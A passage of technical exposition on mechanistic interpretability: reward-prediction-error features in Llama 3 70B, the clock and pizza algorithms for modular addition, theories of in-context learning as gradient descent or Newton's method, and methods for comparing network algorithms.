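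Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to the choices. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, gives a value to each action in each state and replaces V(next) with the value of the best next action. Its negative log-likelihood was 2,729 (lower is better). A short-sighted version with γ = 0 scored 2,864. A model that tends to repeat its most frequent choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

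The short-sighted learner does worse because the first choice is never rewarded directly, so the learner never comes to prefer one side. The comparison shows that Llama's first choices took later rewards into account, but procedures with no prediction error can do this too. For example, Llama could search its prompt for the round with the highest reward and repeat the two choices made in it. Demircan and colleagues did not fit such a model, so the behavioural evidence for Q-learning is only that it fit better than two weak alternatives.

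The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of each of Llama's 80 blocks, or layers. In block 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the δ of the fitted Q-learning model. When the rewards or the routes changed halfway through a game, the feature's activity jumped at the surprising events, much as δ did. A correlation of 0.58 means the two share about a third of their variance. This was the best match among many features, so chance probably inflated the correlation somewhat.

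Setting the feature to zero before each choice made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Setting to zero the feature in the same block that correlated least with δ did not make its play less like a Q-learner's. This control is useful but lenient, because a feature unrelated to δ may hardly be active during the game. When the experimenters fixed the δ feature at −10, features in later blocks tracked δ and the action values less well. Features in this type of autoencoder are never negative, so fixing one at −10 put Llama in a state that no ordinary input produces.

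Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama predicted the moves of artificial Q-learners navigating a grid. Four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the learners' δ were important for its predictions. This supports a somewhat different claim, because a system can track another learner's errors without learning that way itself.

The other task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of items produced by a random walk through a network of three clusters and predicted the next item. Temporal-difference learning can learn which items tend to come soon after a given item by counting visits instead of rewards. For this task, Demircan and colleagues did test another learning rule, which counts how often one item directly follows another. Llama's features matched the temporal-difference error better (0.60) than the surprise computed from those counts (0.18). Switching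 off the best feature reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent; the maximum possible is about 25 per cent. Features that tracked the error soon reappeared in later blocks, which suggests that Llama has other copies of the error or can recompute it.

### What an exchange would add

Demircan and colleagues did not swap the feature's values between inputs. The rat's three trials in the maze illustrate such a test. On trial 2, an error of −0.60 lowered the value of the left arm from 0.60 to 0.48, making the probability of choosing left next 49 per cent. If the experimenter replaced that error with the +0.50 from trial 1, the value should instead rise to 0.70 and the probability to 62 per cent. If a feature in Llama carries δ, replacing its value should shift the next choice by a similarly predictable amount, and only for the action just taken.

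| Kind of evidence | Dopamine system | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fit | Explains blocking, but not the effect of time between rewards | Q-learning beats two simple models |
| Variable correspondence | Dopamine matches δ in tests that separate it from value | Features correlate with δ, up to 0.58 in the game |
| Silencing | Specific changes in the error | Worse performance |
| Setting a variable to chosen values | Driving value-like cells produces the predicted error | Only an abnormal value, −10 |
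| Tests against rival learning rules | Many, with mixed results | One, in the task without rewards |

The evidence that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can carry a temporal-difference error is much stronger than the corresponding evidence for Llama, even though the theory of dopamine has been challenged more seriously. Those challenges come from experiments for which rival theories predict different results, and very few such experiments have been done on Llama. The evidence does support the weaker claim that Llama contains features related to surprise about rewards and uses them when it chooses. We don't yet know whether those features take part in the update that defines temporal-difference learning, but the exchange that would test this is far easier to carry out in Llama than in a mouse.

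## Which algorithm a trained transformer uses: modular addition and in-context learning

Researchers can read and change every number inside a small transformer, but they still disagree about which algorithm some of these networks run. One disagreement concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Most of the experiments use a modulus of 59, and the trained networks answer all 3,481 possible inputs correctly.

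Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out an algorithm for a transformer trained on modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that very similar networks use a different algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

Both algorithms start by placing each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The angle *w* is 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12, *k* is 1 and neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart.

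The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This takes multiplication, because

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies on the line through the centre and 4, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 8. The direction of the midpoint therefore gives half the sum, and the network has to double that angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily. The resulting score is

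|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The table shows its effect with a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1.

| Sum | Difference | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer | Pizza's lead over the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
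| 3 + 5 = 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 2 + 7 = 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one circle, the pizza algorithm can't add 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while a clock network with three circles got them all right.

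Two networks that always give the same answers can therefore differ in their scores. The scores are still outputs, but they carry much more information than the answers, as response times did in the moving-dot experiments.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was held constant, so that its attention only averaged the two numbers' points. In one test, they changed the first number's point slightly, then the second's, and measured how similarly the scores responded. The responses should be identical in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the midpoint. They should generally differ in the clock algorithm, because it multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

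Another test takes how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference and divides it by how much the score varies across all pairs. This ratio should be 0 for a network that implements the pizza algorithm perfectly. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

They also fitted both formulas to the scores of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The clock formula is wrong for this network but explains so much because the two formulas give similar scores. Scores that followed the pizza formula exactly would have a correlation of 0.90 with the clock's, so the clock formula would explain 81 per cent of their variance. Anyone who fitted only the clock formula might well have taken 75 per cent as confirmation. The prediction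 errors computed with a wrong learning rate caused the same problem in brain imaging.

Attention matters because it multiplies the information from each position by a weight that also depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention of intermediate strength and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention became stronger. In wider networks, the switch required stronger attention, and some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and neither algorithm describes these networks.

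### How the middle layer doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by running the network's middle layer of ReLU units on every input, but they did not explain in general how trained weights produce it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) supplied an explanation.

Each unit in the middle layer has a phase φ, which determines the midpoint directions it responds to. If *s* is half the angle of the sum, the unit's activity is proportional to ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)). It then adds to the score of each answer *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + 2φ). With many units whose phases are spread evenly round the circle, the total is close to an integral:

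∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over one full turn. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and that area is the required score, apart from the distance factor.

The trained weights fit this account closely. In the main network of 512 units, a single frequency explained more than 96 per cent of the variance in most units' inputs. The phase of a unit's output was almost exactly twice the phase of its input, and the phases were spread roughly evenly. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks. They also used the integral to prove limits on the layer's error without running it on every input. This proof would have been impossible if the account had left out much of what the layer does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how single-frequency units combine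 into the whole algorithm and how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns.

Yip and colleagues also explained why some networks thought to use the pizza algorithm had scores closer to the clock formula. They found that these networks also use circles with twice the main frequency, which help with pairs of numbers the pizza algorithm handles badly. For example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other on an ordinary clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. When the numbers are 60 degrees apart, 1 and 7 fall on the same point, and their midpoint is no longer the centre. A network can therefore run the pizza algorithm and still produce scores that look like the clock's, so a researcher has to examine the weights to tell which algorithm it uses.

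### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. The general algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a modular sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 9 modulo 12, for example, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. The remainders modulo 3 are 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders modulo 4 are 0 and 1, which add to 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 5, the only number on both lists.

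A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split like this. But a unit with a given frequency still responds to a limited set of possible answers, which are close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Units with different frequencies respond to different sets, and combining the frequencies makes one answer stand out clearly.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did so in the trained networks. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of every type favoured frequencies that divide it exactly. In networks without attention, replacing the input to every unit with a fitted sum of sine waves kept accuracy perfect. In transformers with several layers, the fit for the later layers also needed a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*.

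All of this is consistent with the distinction between clock and pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Likewise, their abstract algorithm requires units that favour the right answer at several frequencies but does not specify how the network computes those units' activity.

### A dispute about fact or about description?

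Some of the same researchers soon made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention use equivalent representations, and that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice.

They grouped the units that share a frequency and studied the inputs to each group as a whole. If every unit responds to *a* and *b* with the same phase, the inputs form a disc, like the pizza's midpoints. If the two phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock would need a circle, which units of this kind can't produce. The two networks published as examples of clock and pizza both had a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each type and measured how much the units' preferred inputs differed between types. The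 distance between networks with ordinary and constant attention was only about 0.03, while the distance between either of these and networks that receive the two numbers side by side was 0.17 or more.

Their other results are less favourable to the claim. They repeated the test that compares the effects of changing each number's point, using every combination of inputs and candidate answer. The two types of network still differed strongly, although some individual networks overlapped. Some units in the ordinary networks also responded directly to the sum *a* + *b*, as the clock requires. The evidence supports the view that the two types are much more alike than their names suggest, but not that they are the same.

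Part of the trouble is that researchers have described the clock in two ways. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, which would make the angle of the sum available before the middle layer. Yip and colleagues attribute it to the middle layer itself. A disc at the input to the middle layer is evidence against the first version but doesn't rule out the second.

An interchange intervention could test the first version. Suppose a researcher runs 4 + 4 and replaces the state that enters the middle layer with the one from 1 + 7, which also equals 8. If attention has already computed the angle of the sum, the scores should not change. If it has computed a midpoint, the score for 8 on the basic circle should fall from 1 to 0. The researcher would have to examine the scores rather than just the answer, because the network's other circles would probably lead it to answer 8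 in both cases.

The dispute is partly about description, because the two algorithms belong to one family at the level of description McCracken and colleagues chose, but not at every level. It is also about whether a particular network computes the angle of the sum before its middle layer, which is a question of fact.

The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) distinguish a network's algorithm from its circuit, the way its units carry out the algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. All the networks that learned to generalise after first memorising the training examples used the same circle-based algorithm. Standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 units, while making the learning signals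 to all units equally large spread it across the equivalent of about 254. The spread-out networks coped better when units were deleted, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, two differences that a description of the algorithm alone would not predict.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A similar question is which algorithm much larger language models use for in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. One explanation is that the model's layers carry out gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network, on a second, small model of the task that exists only in the language model's activity.

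Suppose the prompt gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and asks for the output for 3. The small model predicts *y* = *vx* and has to find *v*. Gradient descent starts with *v* = 0 and repeatedly applies

*v* ← *v* + η × average of (*y* − *vx*)*x*

With a step size η of 0.2, the first step gives *v* = 1 and a prediction of 3. When *v* starts at zero, the prediction after one step is η times the average of *y* × (*x* × query), so each example contributes its output *y*, weighted by how well its input *x* matches the query. Attention without its usual normalisation computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can produce the prediction directly.

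Research on the idea supports three claims of increasing strength:

- Someone can choose a transformer's weights so that it carries out gradient descent.
- Trained transformers behave as if they did.
- Trained transformers compute the quantities that gradient descent computes along the way.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues established the first claim by constructing weights that make one layer of simplified attention carry out one step of gradient descent. They supported the second claim by training such layers on regression problems and comparing them with gradient descent. The trained layers' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent, and changed with the query in closely matching ways.

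Ekin Akyürek and colleagues addressed the third claim in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). They trained probes that could recover quantities such as the fitted weight (*v* in the example) and the total of *x* × *y* over the examples from the later layers. But both an exact solution and the first step of gradient descent need the total of *x* × *y*, so finding it does not favour either. The algorithm that best matched the network's behaviour also depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data.

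### Objections and a faster rival

Lingfeng Shen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether pretrained transformers learn in context by gradient descent. They objected that the supporting experiments had trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. They also noted that the hand-chosen weights had properties that real language models' weights lack. They then compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training the model on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples.

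These are strong objections to extending the results from small models to language models. The comparison with actual training is weaker evidence, because a language model might respond to a prompt by carrying out gradient descent on a small internal model and still differ from a retrained copy of itself.

Deqing Fu and colleagues proposed iterative Newton's method as an alternative in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023). This method also improves its estimate step by step, but it is second-order because it uses information about how the inputs vary. The table gives both methods' predictions for the example, where the right answer is 6.

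| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step here, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains. Fu and colleagues extracted a prediction after each layer of a trained transformer and found that the predictions improved at a rate like that of Newton's method. Each middle layer improved them about as much as three Newton steps would, and gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match that. They also found that transformers can handle data on which gradient descent is very slow.

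This comparison is more informative than comparing final answers, because both methods eventually reach the same answer. It is good evidence that those networks don't run plain gradient descent at one step per layer. But it doesn't establish that they use Newton's method, since any other method that converges as fast would also fit, and the rate of convergence doesn't show which quantities the layers store.

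### Gradient descent with modifications

Most of the early theory dealt with regression and simplified attention. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended it to classification and to standard attention, which uses the softmax function to make the weights add up to 1. They proved that one layer of standard attention can carry out a step of gradient descent in a transformed space, with a step size that depends on the examples and the query. When they trained single layers on a task with five classes, the layers' outputs closely followed the form expected from the theory.

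The modifications make it debatable whether "gradient descent" is still the best description. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a weighted vote among the examples' classes, in which examples closer to the query count more. Statisticians have used such votes since the 1960s, without reference to gradients, and call the method kernel regression. For a single layer, the two descriptions specify the same calculation, so no experiment on that layer can distinguish them. They could differ for several layers, because repeated gradient descent has to pass an improved estimate from one layer to the next.

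Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, analysed a single layer of softmax attention trained to reproduce one step of plain gradient descent on a classification problem. They proved that the layer instead learns a normalised step, which divides the gradient by the loss, a measure of how badly the current estimate fits.

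For a model with one weight θ and two examples at distances 1 and 3 on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is the average of e^(−θ) and e^(−3θ). When θ goes from 1 to 2, the plain gradient shrinks from 0.26 to 0.07, while the normalised gradient shrinks only from 1.24 to 1.04. Plain gradient descent therefore slows down as the fit improves, but the normalised version hardly does.

Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the one they were trained to imitate, but there is a simpler explanation for the difference here. Softmax divides the attention weights by their total, which for this loss is proportional to the loss itself, so the layer normalises whether or not this is useful. Training compensates by multiplying the step by roughly the loss on a typical training input, which makes the plain and normalised steps nearly equal on such inputs.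 A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore see a close match with plain gradient descent. The difference grows when the layer is applied repeatedly and the loss falls. Knowing exactly what a network was trained to imitate is therefore not enough to establish which algorithm it learned.

### Extracting an algorithm from a language model

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied language models trained on ordinary text. Each language model reads a long sequence of symbols generated by a hidden Markov model and predicts the next symbol. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states, usually four in this study, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. As the sequence grows, the language model's predictions typically approach the best possible ones.

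A comparison of 12 language models with several known algorithms, in 75 versions of the task, found no algorithm that matched the models everywhere. It ruled out the Baum–Welch algorithm, which explicitly estimates the properties of the hidden process and does much better than the models on short sequences. Of the three kinds of algorithm that remained, two predict from a fixed number of recent symbols, and the third, called spectral, uses statistics of how often symbols follow one another.

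The researchers then looked for each algorithm's quantities inside Qwen3-1.7B, using linear probes and interchange interventions.

The probes and the exchanges often gave different results. In one version of the task, the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good prediction had to combine many symbols. A probe could easily read the prediction based on the latest symbol alone, but exchanging that information had almost no effect on the output. When the symbols were nearly noiseless, the same exchange worked about as well as exchanging the ideal estimate of the hidden state. In the noisy version, probes also found the ideal estimate in the first few layers, but exchanging even the model's whole internal state at one position there had little effect. A likely reason is that later layers could still read the original symbols from the other positions in the text. In another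 model, OLMo-2-1B, which did the task poorly, probes read the estimate well but every exchange failed.

Predictions from a window of recent symbols had the strongest effect across both versions. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations that look only a limited way back and resemble gradient descent. Their results are strong evidence about what information the model uses, but weak evidence about its learning rule. For the window algorithm, they exchanged the prediction of the next symbol, which is close to the output of any model that predicts similarly. The weights the model applies to recent symbols would show how it learns, but the main evidence for those weights is a probe, and exact regression could produce them as well as gradient descent could.

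### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

All these studies started from a list of candidate algorithms. Thousands of explanations fitted one tiny network, which suggests that no such list is likely to be complete. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first identifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

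The method makes a variant of the first network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether the first network's internal activity is more like its variant's or more like the second network's. It repeats this many times and does the same starting from the second network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

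1 − |(share of rounds won by the first network's variants) + (share won by the second's) − 1|

The score is 1 if the variants win half the rounds in each direction, 0.3 if they win 90 per cent in one direction and 80 per cent in the other, and 0 if they always win.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count. For each program, they made 100 networks with the technique that Gupta and colleagues had used to plant algorithms. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

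Sun and Toneva next compared language models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier research had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their internal activity differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also matched a GPT-2 model more closely than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The sorting and counting networks are better evidence, because networks with the same program matched even when their designs differed.

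The method avoids naming an algorithm, but researchers still need to know which parts of each network matter for the task. For the names task, this information came from earlier circuit studies, so an error in a published circuit would carry over into the comparison. Researchers also have to choose a level of description, because Sun and Toneva found that equivalence between algorithms gives absurd results without one. A clock network and a pizza network could therefore count as equivalent at the level of approximate cosets but different at the level of angles and midpoints.
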